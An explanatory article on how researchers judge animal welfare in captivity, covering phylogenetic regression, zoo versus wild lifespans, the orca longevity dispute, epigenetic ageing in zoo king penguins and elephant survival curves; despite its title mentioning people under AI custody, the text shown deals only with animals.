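# Why some species thrive in captivity and others decline, and what this suggests about people under AI custody

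## How researchers judge whether a species does well in captivity

Zoos, aquariums, farms, laboratories and private owners keep many species of wild animals. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and Mason (2018) report in *Phylogenetic comparative methods* that the zoos sharing records through Species360, an international database, hold nearly 4,000 species of land vertebrates. In captivity, keepers limit the animals' space, supply their food, shelter and care, and decide which animals live together. Some species live long and breed freely under these conditions, while others die early, lose their young or walk the same few metres of fence for hours.

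Closely related species often differ in how well they do in captivity. Georgia Mason, who studies animal welfare at the University of Guelph in Canada, pointed to such pairs in a 2010 review, *Species differences in responses to captivity*. Ring-tailed lemurs do well in zoos, but gentle lemurs do badly. Bottlenose dolphins adjust to pools better than orcas, the largest dolphins. Budgerigars breed readily in cages, whereas cockatoos, which are also parrots, are prone to plucking out their feathers.

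Both members of each pair get regular meals, veterinary care and safety from predators, in broadly similar conditions, so neither captivity alone nor the broad type of animal can explain why one does worse. Something in the natural life of the gentle lemur or the orca may fit badly with an enclosure, or keepers may unintentionally look after one species better than the other. To choose between these explanations, researchers first need to agree on what doing well means, which is difficult.

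### What counts as doing well

A workable definition of thriving is that the animals survive and breed at least as well as a protected wild population and show few signs of stress. No single measure covers all of this, so researchers use survival, infant deaths, breeding, stress physiology and abnormal behaviour. Any one of these can mislead on its own.

Survival is the easiest measure to interpret. Zoo animals should be compared with a protected wild population, because a lower death rate than that of a poached population is weak evidence that a species does well in captivity. Researchers still argue about the lifespans of zoo elephants, partly because they disagree about the right comparison. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* compares zoo and wild records for 59 mammal species on four measures: longevity, the baseline yearly death rate,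 the age at which deaths begin to rise with ageing, and the speed of that rise. A species does better in zoos on a given measure if it lives longer there, has a lower baseline death rate, or has a later or slower rise in deaths.

For many species, nobody has followed a wild population long enough to compare its survival with that of zoo animals. Researchers can instead divide the average zoo lifespan by the longest lifespan on record for the species, which adjusts for the tendency of large species to outlive small ones. Mellor and Mason (2023), in *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing*, quote 36% for female giraffes and 59% for female Arabian oryx. Zoos sometimes kill healthy surplus animals, which lowers the average for reasons unrelated to health. The giraffe and oryx percentages therefore exclude every animal that died within two years of birth, which means they also omit infant deaths.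 Some animals also become untraceable in zoo databases when they move between institutions. Even an accurate lifespan is an incomplete measure of welfare, because an animal safe from hunger and predators may spend its extra years pacing.

Researchers also use infant mortality to judge welfare. A mother under stress may neglect her young, so heavy losses can be a sign that she is coping badly. In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) used the records of 13,518 zoo births in 42 species of Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and weasels. They counted deaths before the age of 366 days. About 75% of African wild dogs born in zoos never reach adulthood. But infants also die of infection or cold, or because a first-time mother lacks experience, and death records rarely distinguish these causes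 from stress. Species also differ in how helpless their newborns are, which the researchers corrected for by using the age at which the young open their eyes as a simple proxy.

Breeding success is easy to count but harder to interpret. Poor welfare can reduce libido, fertility and parental care, so a species that hardly breeds may well be under strain. But keepers decide which animals meet, and an animal may simply dislike the mate it is given. Inbreeding may also reduce breeding success. *Nature calls* (Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues, 2021) found lower hatch rates in parrot species with small captive populations, possibly for genetic reasons. Breeding well does not guarantee good welfare either. American mink breed even in the intensive conditions of fur farms, yet they appear in the records of pacing that Bandeli and colleagues collected.

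Stress hormones may give a more direct measure of how an animal is doing. When an animal perceives a threat, its adrenal glands release glucocorticoids, hormones such as cortisol that divert the body's resources to immediate survival. Researchers measure them in blood, ideally drawn within three minutes of disturbing the animal, since handling raises the level. They can also use droppings, which reflect the average level over several hours or days. If levels stay high for long, the animal may lose weight, resist disease less well and stop breeding.

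In *Chronic captivity stress in wild animals is highly species-specific*, Fischer and Romero (2019) reviewed 59 studies of how glucocorticoids, a group of stress hormones, change when people take animals from the wild. They counted a paper more than once if it reported different patterns in different groups. Glucocorticoids were above the wild level at the end of the study period in 25 studies, rose and then fell back towards it in 16, did not change in ten, and ended up lower in eight. About half of the species do seem to settle down in time, as many biologists assume newly caught animals do. However, of the eleven species measured after three months or more, five still had raised levels. Animals also lost weight in 23 of 36 studies, although they had ample food, and in 14 of those 23 they did not regain it before the study ended.

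These results are hard to turn into a ranking of species. White rhinos had raised glucocorticoids after 75 days in captivity, while in many black rhinos from the same study the hormones spiked for two weeks and then dropped well below the level at capture. *Validation of an Enzyme Immunoassay to Measure Faecal Glucocorticoid Metabolites*, a study of brushtail possums in wildlife rehabilitation, points out that prolonged stress can also lower these hormones, so the drop does not show that the black rhinos were calmer. Results can also differ within a species. One team found that the hormones fell over six weeks in house sparrows, while another found no fall in 66 days. Fischer and Romero also left out animals born in captivity, so their figures describe the shock of capture better than the ordinary life of a zoo-born animal.

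Researchers also look at behaviour, especially stereotypic behaviour, which is repetitive, abnormal and brought on by poor conditions. Mellor and Mason say it may come from frustration, repeated attempts to cope, or impairment of the brain. Carnivores typically walk the same route over and over, which may begin as an attempt to get out. Hoofed animals chew bars or roll their tongues, some primates pull out hair, and some parrots damage their feathers. Researchers report either the share of animals that show stereotypic behaviour or the share of the day that affected animals spend on it.

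Published studies include too many animals that pace to show how common pacing is, because scientists testing a new toy or feeding method like to recruit animals that already do it. Pacing also outlasts its cause, and keepers find it hard to stop without drugs such as fluoxetine (Prozac). A bear that paces in a good enclosure may have started in a bad one.

The measures sometimes agree. Mellor and Mason compared seven hoofed species that had reports of stereotypic behaviour with 14 that had none. Average zoo lifespan, as a percentage of the species' maximum, was about seven points lower in the stereotypic species (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). Mellor and Mason call the result provisional because some species were represented by fewer than five animals. The measures agree less in carnivores, where the size of a species' home range, the area an animal uses in the wild over a year, predicts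 its pacing but did not predict juvenile deaths in the most recent data. The evidence that a species does badly in captivity is much stronger when two or three measures show it than when only one does.

### Three checks before comparing species

Accurate measurements can still produce a false comparison, and Mason's 2010 review sets out three things to check.

Normal death rates differ between species, so researchers compare captive animals with wild members of the same species. Fur seals breed on crowded beaches where many pups die of hunger, injury or disease. An aquarium that loses the same proportion of pups is doing no worse than the wild, but that death rate would be alarming in a species that rarely loses its young. When Mason and her colleague Ros Clubb first found high infant mortality in captive carnivores with large home ranges, they collected death rates from the wild to check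 whether these species lose many young there too.

Species also differ in how they show distress. Some pace, while others sit still and stop responding, so an observer who counts only pacing will record the apathetic animals as content. Clubb and Mason note in *Pacing polar bears and stoical sheep* (2004) that even closely related species often react differently to pain. Prey animals may have evolved to hide it, since a limping antelope attracts predators. If so, keepers should see more sudden deaths and fewer long illnesses in prey species. Mellor and colleagues listed this prediction as untested in 2018. These differences are a good reason to use more than one measure, and to compare carnivores with each other before comparing them with sheep.

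Finally, keepers house species in systematically different ways. Carnivores that roam widely in the wild often live in zoo enclosures with little cover, so if they pace more than other species, the lack of cover might be the cause. In the study that found this pattern, home range still predicted pacing after the researchers added cover to their statistical model. But researchers can only adjust for conditions that someone has recorded, and many features of zoo life, such as noise or the keeper's skill, have not been recorded.

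### Why ten species are not ten observations

Even with reliable figures, plotting one point per species and drawing a line through the points can mislead, because related species resemble each other in hundreds of ways at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone suspects animals pace in zoos because they miss climbing, and collects figures for five fox species and five cat species. For each species, they record the percentage of active time spent climbing in the wild and the percentage of the day spent pacing in the zoo.

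| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 | Species 4 | Species 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes: climbing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Foxes: pacing | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cats: climbing | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Cats: pacing | 16 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 16 |

An ordinary regression on these ten points looks superb. Each extra point of climbing goes with 0.93 points more pacing, climbing accounts for 90% of the variation, and the chance of so strong a pattern arising by accident is below one in a thousand. Now look at the foxes alone. The foxes that climb more pace no more than the others, and the same is true of the cats. All the support for the idea comes from one fact, that cats as a group climb more and pace more than foxes as a group. Cats also have retractable claws, eat little but meat and mostly live alone, and any of these could be the reason. (Mellor and colleagues make the same argument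 with imaginary flamingos and swallows.)

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein found a way round the problem, which was to analyse the differences that have built up between species since they split. These differences, called contrasts, are independent of one another even though the species are not. Ten species give nine contrasts. In the example, eight of them compare animals within a family, where climbing and pacing have no connection, and only one compares cats with foxes. Once each contrast is scaled by the evolutionary time behind it, a researcher can analyse all nine with ordinary statistics.

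Most researchers now use a more flexible form of the phylogenetic comparative method, called phylogenetic generalised least squares. It starts from the usual regression equation:

y = Xb + e

Here y lists the outcome for each species, such as time spent pacing. X lists the traits that might predict it, b holds the slopes that the researcher wants to know, and e holds the errors, meaning whatever the traits leave unexplained. Ordinary regression treats every error as independent of the others. The phylogenetic version lets the errors covary according to the family tree:

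Var(e) = σ²C

The term σ² is the overall size of the errors, and C is a square table with a row and a column for every species. Each entry off the diagonal is the share of evolutionary history, counted from the root of the tree, that two species have in common. Lecture material from UBC, the University of British Columbia, includes such a table for five primates. Humans and orangutans have an entry of 0.79, humans and macaques 0.51, humans and spider monkeys 0.38, and humans and bushbabies zero, because those two lineages part at the root. Using the table, the computer estimates the slopes as

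b = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

The inverse of C makes this correction by giving less weight to what all the species on a branch of the tree share, and more to differences between close relatives.

Closely related species tend to be very similar in body size, but hardly at all in some behaviours. The method accounts for this by multiplying every off-diagonal entry in C by a number called lambda (λ). At λ = 1, the errors covary exactly as the tree predicts if traits drifted at random over time, and the result is the same as with Felsenstein's contrasts. At λ = 0, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the method becomes ordinary regression. At λ = 0.5, the entry for humans and orangutans drops from 0.79 to about 0.40.

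In the example of the cats and foxes, suppose the entry from the tree is 0.9 for two species of the same family and zero for a cat and a fox. The slope is then 0.93 at λ = 0, 0.71 at λ = 0.5 and 0.21 at λ = 1, where it is no longer distinguishable from zero (p is about 0.4). The result therefore depends heavily on lambda, which researchers normally estimate by finding the value that makes the data most probable. Ten species are too few for that. The invented figures fit λ = 0 and λ = 1 almost equally well, although climbing seems decisive at λ = 0 and irrelevant at λ = 1. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 20 species, and estimates from real data vary widely. In the models of Bandeli and colleagues, lambda was 0.52 for pacing against home range in 23 species, and 0.02 for juvenile deaths against home range in 33.

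Researchers usually start with a hypothesis and collect one value per species for the outcome and for each trait, preferably the median, so that one unusual animal doesn't distort it. They leave out species with too few individuals; the carnivore studies require at least five. They fit the model using a published evolutionary tree, then refit it on many slightly different trees because the true tree is uncertain. They add housing and body size to the model in case either is the real cause. Finally, they remove each species in turn to check whether the result depends on a single one, such as the polar bear.

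Comparing species yields only correlations, often modest ones. Home range accounted for only about 18% of the variation in carnivore pacing. But these comparisons can address questions that experiments can't, such as whether intelligence makes captivity harder for an animal. Researchers can't make half of a group of parrots less intelligent and compare the two halves, but they can compare parrot species that already differ in intelligence.

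### The explanations on offer

The idea with the most research behind it is mismatch, a difference between the conditions in which a species evolved and those in which people keep it. A species should do worst where its enclosure differs most from its life in the wild in some way that matters to the animal. That qualification is important because every enclosure differs from the wild in countless ways, and most of the differences may be harmless. For instance, in an analysis of 78 species, Mellor and colleagues found that ruminants from the tropics do not live relatively shorter lives in the zoos of cooler countries. Heated barns presumably protect them from the cold.

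Harm is more likely where the activity itself matters to the animal. Biologists say an animal has a behavioural need when it stays motivated to do something even though its keepers already supply the result, as when a fed animal keeps searching for food. Mismatch could also explain Mason's pairs, since close relatives can lead very different lives. *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates* pooled studies of enrichment, meaning the objects, tasks and choices that keepers add to an enclosure to improve welfare. A primate's taxonomic family did not predict how well enrichment worked. The paper suggests that a species' natural ecology may matter more than its ancestry, though some families had few studies, so the analysis could have missed a real effect.

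Behaviourally flexible species may do better in captivity because they can adjust to new conditions. A species that eats many foods, lives in many habitats or has moved into cities already copes with novelty, so it should also cope better with a zoo. By this reasoning, generalists should do better than specialists, and so should invasive species, which by definition have succeeded somewhere new. Tolerance of people is also part of this explanation. In 1950 the Swiss zoo director Heini Hediger argued that species that fear humans are likely to have problems in captivity. Researchers can measure this fear by how close a person can come before a wild animal flees.

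The literature contains two opposite predictions about how intelligence affects a species' welfare in captivity. Intelligent species should adjust more easily because they can learn new habits, or they should suffer more because an enclosure gives them so little to do. Both arguments are plausible, so data are needed to decide between them.

Conservation biologists have long used the same comparative methods to study why some species are closer to extinction than others. Large bodies, slow breeding, narrow diets and dependence on one kind of habitat all tend to raise the risk. If these traits make a species bad at handling sudden change caused by people, they could also cause problems in zoos, and threatened species should then do worse in captivity than relatives that aren't threatened. The species that most need captive breeding would then be the worst at it. This is hard to test because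 threatened species often have small captive populations and keepers with little experience of them, and either could reduce breeding regardless of the species' traits.

The main rival to all these explanations is quality of care. Gentle lemurs might do badly because zoos know less about them than about ring-tailed lemurs. There is direct evidence that management matters. In the analysis of 78 ruminant species, based on records of 166,901 animals, species with a studbook lived a larger share of their maximum lifespan than species without one. A studbook is a register of every animal in a coordinated breeding programme, and it usually brings closer planning and shared advice. However, the effects of care and natural traits are hard to separate. Leaf-eating ruminants need fresh branches, which are expensive and awkward to supply, so when they do badly, the cause is partly the care they receive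 and partly the needs of the species.

Researchers can separate the effects of housing from those of species traits in two ways. They can include both in a single model, as a team led by Lewis did in 2022 for 38 species of hoofed animals. They can also change the enclosure and see whether the animals' behavior changes. If animals pace because they lack something they would have in the wild, supplying it should reduce the pacing. Young animals that have not yet begun to pace provide the fairest test, because old habits persist.

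## Longer lives in zoos, and which species gain most

A zoo protects its animals from many of the things that kill them in the wild. Fences keep predators out, food arrives every day, and vets treat infections and injuries. The species that lose the largest share of their animals to these dangers in the wild should therefore gain the most years of life in zoos. A species that loses a third of its adults every year has much more to gain than one whose adults rarely die before old age.

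Gains in lifespan can be uneven. If the death rate is the same at every age, halving it doubles the average lifespan. Suppose 5% of a population dies every year. Of 100 animals, 95 survive the first year, about 90 the second, and so on. The average lifespan is the sum 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which equals 1/0.05, or 20 years. If 2.5% die each year, the same sum gives 40 years.

In an invented example with two species, a small antelope loses 30% of its adults a year in the wild, 20 points of that to predators and hunger. A zoo that removes both dangers cuts the death rate to 10% and raises the average lifespan from about 3 years to 10. A much larger animal loses only 3% a year, one point of that to predators and hunger, so the same protection raises its average lifespan from about 33 years to 50. If captivity also added two points to each death rate, through stress or unsuitable food, the antelope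 would still live about 8 years, but the larger animal would live only 25, less than in the wild.

Biologists call this difference between species "pace of life". Fast species live short lives and have many young, and slow species are the opposite. If the arithmetic is roughly right, zoos should lengthen the lives of fast species a lot and those of slow species little or not at all.

### Fifty-nine mammals compared

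Morgane Tidière and colleagues tested this prediction on 59 mammal species from eight orders in their 2016 paper, *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*. They used published life tables, which list how many animals survive to each age, for wild animals and Species360 records of captive-born animals for zoos. They included zoo data for a species' males or females only if at least 25 of that sex had been alive at age one.

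Longevity here means the age by which 90% of the animals alive at one year have died. This prevents a single very old animal from distorting the result. It also leaves out first-year deaths, which are hard to count in the wild and in zoos include the killing of surplus young males.

By this measure, 84% of the species lived longer in zoos (85% for males and 83% for females). They included every carnivore in the sample, even though carnivores are known for pacing. Most species also did better in zoos on the other measures, but by smaller majorities. The yearly death rate in the safest part of adult life was lower in zoos for about 62% of species. Death rates began to rise with age at the same time or later in zoos for 69%, and rose more slowly for 73%.

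To see which species gained most, the team plotted longevity in zoos against longevity in the wild, both on a logarithmic scale. The slope would be 1 if every species gained by the same percentage. It was 0.330 for males (95% confidence interval 0.191 to 0.469) and 0.351 for females (0.246 to 0.456). Using the slope for males, a species that lives twice as long as another in the wild should live only about 1.26 times as long in a zoo (2^0.330).

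The table applies this to males of three species. It assumes that males of the first species live 5 years in the wild and 10 in a zoo. Those figures are invented, because the published intercepts do not make sense as logarithms of years. The other zoo figures follow from the slope.

| Longevity in the wild | Predicted longevity in zoos | Zoo divided by wild |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 2.0 |
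| 10 years | 12.6 years | 1.26 |
| 20 years | 15.8 years | 0.79 |

Each doubling of wild lifespan cuts the ratio of zoo to wild lifespan by 37%. If one species lives twice as long in zoos as in the wild, a species that lives four times as long as the first in the wild would lose about a fifth of its lifespan in zoos. The point at which real species go from gaining to losing depends on the starting ratio, but for any slope below 1, the ratio falls as wild lifespan rises.

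The slope for the yearly death rate was almost zero (−0.010 in both sexes), so a species' death rate in the wild hardly predicts its death rate in a zoo. The researchers attribute this to zoos giving very different species much the same protection and care. Death rates that are high in the wild typically fall to the zoo level, while very low ones typically rise to it. Female elephants, which the team plotted for comparison but did not analyse, also lived longer in the wild.

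Errors in the wild data could explain some of this. If researchers underestimate how long a species lives in the wild, it will appear to gain more in zoos than it does, and errors of this kind flatten the slope. But for errors alone to turn a true slope of 1 into 0.33, they would have to make up about two-thirds of the variation in wild longevity, which is hard to believe for a sample that ranges from rabbits to lions. The pattern was also the same whether the wild figures came from following individuals through life or from less reliable methods, and adding body size did not change it. The flat slope for yearly death rates is less certain, because a death rate at one point in life is harder to measure than a lifespan.

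The team's more important caveat is that the figures for slow, long-lived species reflect the zoos of much earlier decades, so some of these species' apparent disadvantage may since have disappeared. To avoid counting only the animals that die young, the team restricted the analysis to generations that had almost entirely died out. They included animals born before 2013 minus three-quarters of the species' record lifespan. For a species with a record of 12 years, this means births before 2004, and for one with a record of 60 years, births before 1968. The researchers also suggest that slow species may age faster in zoos because they start breeding earlier there.

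Life expectancy estimates for zoo chimpanzees, a slow species, depend on the period studied. *Comparative survival analyses among captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in America and Japan* used records of 730 American zoo chimpanzees from 1975 to 2020, while an earlier analysis covered 524 animals from 1963 to 2003. Median life expectancy was higher in the newer data, especially for females, and the paper attributes this partly to modern management.

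Differences in lifespan between the sexes also support the idea that zoos lengthen lives by removing outside dangers. In many species these dangers kill more of one sex than the other, for instance because males fight or travel more, so removing them should bring the lifespans of the two sexes closer together. *Sexual selection drives sex difference in adult life expectancy* (Staerk, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared male and female adult life expectancy in 528 mammal and 648 bird species in zoos, with wild data for 110 of these species. Among the mammals with both kinds of data, the average female advantage was about 19% in the wild and 13% in zoos. Among the birds, where males usually live longer, the male advantage fell from about 27% in the wild to 5% in zoos. The wild estimates varied widely, but the gap narrowed in both groups. Since it did not close, some of the difference must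 come from the animals' own biology.

### Marine mammals since the nineteenth century

If old husbandry explains part of the poor results for slow species, their survival should have improved as zoos did. Tidière, Colchero and colleagues (2023), in *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, tested this with records of 8,864 harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and common bottlenose dolphins held between 1829 and 2020. They divided the records into three or four periods and estimated the risk of death at each age x as

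μ(x) = exp(a₀ − a₁x) + c + exp(b₀ + b₁x)

The first term is the risk of dying in infancy, which falls as the animal grows. The constant c is a risk that stays the same throughout life, and the last term is the effect of ageing. The researchers could use this curve to calculate average lifespans even though some animals were still alive and others had uncertain birth dates.

Before 1990, between 22% and 51% of the animals died in their first year, depending on species and sex. From 2005 to 2020, the range was 8% to 26%. Life expectancy at age one also rose in every group, by a factor of 1.04 to 3.40 from the earliest period to the latest. Deaths became more concentrated in old age, as they did in human populations during industrialisation. The researchers credit better diets, water treatment and veterinary care. They also mention training, which lets keepers examine a cooperative sea lion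 without an anaesthetic.

Females of the four species now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild, and males 1.77 to 3.24 times. Before 1990, zoo and wild lifespans were broadly similar, except in polar bears, which already lived longer in zoos. These gains are larger than the 2016 results would suggest, because polar bears and dolphins are not fast-living animals. Pace of life seems to affect how much a species gains under a given standard of care, but that standard can also change a great deal.

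The comparison over time is stronger than the comparison with the wild. The researchers had only one or two wild populations for each species, and one of the two dolphin populations, in Florida's Indian River Lagoon, has health problems caused by human activity. The other, in the Gulf of Mexico, gave similar results, but neither is clearly the protected population that a fair comparison needs. The zoo data also leave out the American marine park company SeaWorld and some unaccredited zoos where care may be worse. The researchers excluded animals of unknown sex, most of which had died in their first year, so the true infant death rates were probably higher. Dolphin survival may have improved partly because a smaller share of captive dolphins were wild-born. Most captive dolphins before 1990 had been caught in the wild, and wild-born dolphins survived less well. Many of the researchers work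 for zoos or zoo associations.

### The dispute over orcas

Even an excellent aquarium could not lengthen orcas' lives by much. In healthy wild populations, fewer than 2% of adults die each year, so protection from hunger and accidents can save very few of them. Researchers disagree about whether aquariums shorten orcas' lives.

Older studies found that killer whales died at a higher rate in captivity than in the wild. *Towards a New Paradigm of Non-Captive Research on Cetacean Cognition* (Marino and Frohoff, 2011) cites three estimates of annual mortality in captivity, one of 7.0% and two of 6.2%, compared with 2.3% in the wild. Two analyses published in 2015 reached very different results. Jett and Ventre found a median survival time of 12.0 years in American facilities and 4.4 years elsewhere. Robeck and colleagues estimated a life expectancy of 47.7 years in captivity, about the same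 as in the wild.

These figures are hard to compare because some are death rates, some are medians and some are averages. The table puts them on one scale by assuming that the death rate is the same at every age. The median is the age by which half the animals have died, and under this assumption it is 69% of the average, so a median of 12 years corresponds to an average of about 17.

| Estimate | Deaths per year | Average lifespan |
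|---|---|---|
| Captive, older estimates | 6.2% to 7.0% | 14 to 16 years |
| Captive in the US, Jett and Ventre | about 5.6% | about 17 years |
| Captive, Robeck's team | about 2.1% | 47.7 years |
| Wild, older estimate | 2.3% | about 43 years |

A difference of a few percentage points in the yearly death rate determines whether captive orcas live as long as wild ones or less than half as long. Because orcas live so long, small errors in the death rate can greatly change estimates of their lifespan, as can the choice of which animals to count.

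Marino, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *An update on captive cetacean welfare*, side with Jett and Ventre. Lori Marino works for the Whale Sanctuary Project, which wants to move captive whales to coastal sanctuaries. Her team accepts that median survival in captivity rose from 3.9 years for orcas that entered before 1985 to 11.8 years for those that entered later, and that captive bottlenose dolphins live at least as long as those in some wild populations. But they point out that most captive orcas do not reach 30, while wild females live to about 46 to 50 on average and wild males to about 30. They consider the figure of 47.7 years controversial.

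In an earlier review, Marino and colleagues had rejected the estimate of 47.7 years because it assumes a constant death rate, when the rate changes with age and has fallen over the decades. Jaakkola, Bruck and colleagues (2020) replied in *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* that the older studies make the same assumption. Anyone who rejects the 47.7-year estimate for this reason must also reject the estimates that made captivity look bad. Jaakkola works at the Dolphin Research Center in Florida, though she and her co-authors disagree about whether people should keep orcas.

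Their other main objection is that the captive and wild studies start counting at different ages. Jett and Ventre calculated how many captive orcas reach certain ages, starting from birth and including stillbirths. The wild studies started at six months, after the most dangerous part of a calf's life. Estimates of how many wild calves die before six months range from 37% to 50%. If 42% die before then and 80% of the survivors reach the age of 15, only 46% of wild newborns reach 15, but a study that starts at six months would report 80%. In captivity about 26% of calves die in the first six months, so on these figures captive calves do no worse than wild ones.

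Other choices of method make captivity look better than it is. Marino and Frohoff note that one standard method leaves out the first 60 days after capture because so many animals die then. In bottlenose dolphins, the risk of death rises sixfold immediately after capture and after every transfer between facilities.

The wild figures also vary. Jaakkola and colleagues point out that published averages range from 30 to 50 years for females and from 19 to 31 for males, depending on the population and period. *Killer whale (Orcinus orca) population dynamics*, a study of orcas off Norway, found that yearly survival fell after 2012, when the herring they eat moved to new wintering grounds. It dropped from 99.8% to 95.5% in adult females and from 98.5% to 86.4% in adult males. Some of the missing animals may have moved away, but the paper also gives human-caused deaths as a possible reason. Comparing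 an aquarium with this population would make the aquarium look good but would show little about how orcas cope with captivity.

There is good evidence that captive orcas died much younger than wild ones in earlier decades, and that the gap has since narrowed. It is unclear whether it has closed. The 2025 review still relies on the two analyses from 2015, and settling the question would require following captive and wild orcas from the same age with the same method. Even on the most favourable estimate, captive orcas live about as long as wild ones, without the large gains that Tidière and colleagues report for seals and sea lions.

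### King penguins that live longer but age faster

Survival figures show when animals die, but not their condition before then. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines both. It compares the survival of 1,895 wild penguins from the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean with that of 305 zoo penguins. Median survival for males was 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild, and the figures for females were almost the same. At any given age, a zoo penguin's risk of death was less than half that of a wild one.

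The team then used an epigenetic clock to estimate how fast the birds were ageing. DNA carries chemical tags called methyl groups, which help control gene activity. At some places on the DNA, the number of tags changes predictably with age, so researchers can train a computer model to estimate an animal's age from a blood sample. If the estimate is higher than the real age, the animal has an accelerated epigenetic age. In humans this is linked to poorer health and earlier death, as Neal, Whitney and colleagues (2025) note in *Epigenetic and accelerated age in captive olive baboons (Papio anubis)*, but there is little evidence from other primates and even less from penguins.

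Cristofari and colleagues built their clock from 64 blood samples of living males of known age. Wild birds supplied 34 samples, and birds in two zoos, in Zurich and Tenerife, supplied the rest. The researchers narrowed about 2.7 million usable DNA sites to some 10,000 whose tags changed with age. They trained the clock on 63 samples, used it to estimate the age of the remaining one, and repeated this for every sample.

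Zoo penguins were 6.48 years older on an epigenetic clock than wild penguins of the same chronological age. A clock trained only on wild birds gave a gap of 3.83 years, and a simple average of the age-related sites gave 2.63. The researchers conclude that the true gap is probably between 2.63 and 6.48 years, in a species that can live for about 40 years. They compare this gap with the difference between human smokers and non-smokers at the extremes of epigenetic ageing.

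The researchers explain the result by differences in how wild and zoo birds live. A wild king penguin may swim up to 1,200 kilometres in a few days to find food, then fast for weeks while it incubates an egg. In a zoo it eats regularly, swims much less and often lives under artificial light. The zoo birds were not overweight, but the team found differences in the tags on genes that control growth, cell repair and the response to food. This fits the idea that constant feeding and low activity keep the body in a state of growth and reduce its maintenance.

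The researchers compare this change with the shift to a Western lifestyle in humans. People in rich countries also have reliable food, medical care and protection from most dangers, and many sit indoors for much of the day. They live long lives but may not spend all the extra years in good health. The comparison is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but wild penguins fast for weeks and swim hundreds of kilometres for food, which people do not normally do. The team estimates that a penguin with a wild bird's activity and a zoo bird's safety might survive 5% to 20% longer. They translate this into roughly 4 to 15 extra years for humans, a step they call "speculative at best".

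The study can't show that faster epigenetic ageing harms the penguins. Every bird in the clock sample was still alive, so nobody knows whether those with the oldest epigenetic ages die sooner, and the team did not measure illness or frailty. The study also can't identify the cause, because diet, exercise, light and microbes all change together in a zoo. The gap was about the same size in younger and older adults, so it may come from how the birds grew up as chicks. The study included only one wild population, so some of the difference could be specific to the Crozet Islands.

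Extra food and medical care can also slow epigenetic ageing. Wolf, Babayan and colleagues (2026), in *Epigenetic Clocks Uncover the Natural History of Ageing in Wild Mice*, gave wild wood mice near Edinburgh extra food and drugs against intestinal worms, and the treated mice aged more slowly by the study's clock. These mice still ranged freely and had been living with parasites and food shortages, whereas king penguins have evolved to go without food for weeks. The effect of extra food may depend on what a species is adapted to and on what else changes along with the food. It may also depend on the clock, since each clock uses only a small selection of DNA sites and can miss changes elsewhere.

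Still, the two penguin results are compatible. A wild penguin that grows too weak to hunt or escape a predator soon dies, while a zoo penguin in the same condition is fed and treated by a vet. Protection can therefore lengthen an animal's life without making it healthier, and may let it live for years in a condition that would kill it in the wild.

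## Elephants: short lives in zoos and the dispute over the figures

Elephants live long and breed slowly, so safety from predators and hunger can add few years to their lifespans. Since 2008, researchers have argued about whether zoos shorten elephants' lives. That year, Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues reported in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* that females born in European zoos lived less than half as long as females in two protected populations in Africa and Asia.

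The team used records of more than 4,500 elephants, but only 786 of these, 302 African and 484 Asian females, lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. There were too few males to analyse. The team compared the African zoo elephants with 1,089 females in and around Amboseli National Park in Kenya, where researchers have followed individual animals since 1972. It compared the Asian zoo elephants with 2,905 females that worked for the state logging company in Burma (Myanmar). Both populations generally had enough food and water and lived largely free of hunting, so the team thought zoos should at least match them.

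| Females | Median lifespan | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years | 16.4 to unknown |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 years | 33.8 to 40.3 |
| African, Amboseli, without deaths caused by people | 56.0 years | 51.5 to unknown |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 years | 17.7 to 34.0 |
| Asian, born in timber camps | 41.7 years | 38.2 to 44.6 |

These medians include calves that died in their first year, but not stillborn or premature ones. The zoo figures also leave out elephants imported from the wild, which made up most of the zoo population. According to *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, a longer draft by the same team, zoo-born animals were 6.7% of the females in 1960 and 18.6% in 2004.

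### Measuring lifespan when some elephants are still alive

Some of the elephants were still alive when the records ended. Leaving them out would make lifespans look too short, because early deaths are overrepresented among the animals that had already died. Researchers therefore draw a survival curve, which counts each animal for as long as it was under observation. An elephant aged eight when the records end, which statisticians call censored, counts as a survivor up to that age and then drops out of the calculation.

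In an invented example, ten females are born in zoos. Two die at the age of 5, one at 12 and one at 17. When the records end, four of the survivors are 8 years old, one is 20 and one is 25.

| Age | Elephants still under observation | Deaths | Share that survive this age | Share surviving from birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 in 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 in 4 | 60% |
| 17 | 3 | 1 | 2 in 3 | 40% |

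Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the share of elephants that survive the new age. For example, 80% times three-quarters gives 60%. The curve first drops below half at age 17, so the median lifespan is 17 years, even though six of the ten elephants are still alive. The other four died at an average age of under 10.

The death at 17 has a large effect on the curve because only three elephants had reached that age. If that animal had lived, the curve would have stayed at 60% and there would be no median. Real data can have the same problem. The upper limit for zoo-born African females is unknown because the upper edge of their survival curve never fell to half.

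A median of this kind also lags behind changes in zoo care. An elephant had to be born by 1988 to reach 17 by 2005, so the curve beyond age 17 is based only on animals born by then. Calves that died in the 1960s count as much as calves that died in 2004. If zoos had halved infant deaths in 2000, the median published in 2008 would have shown little of the change.

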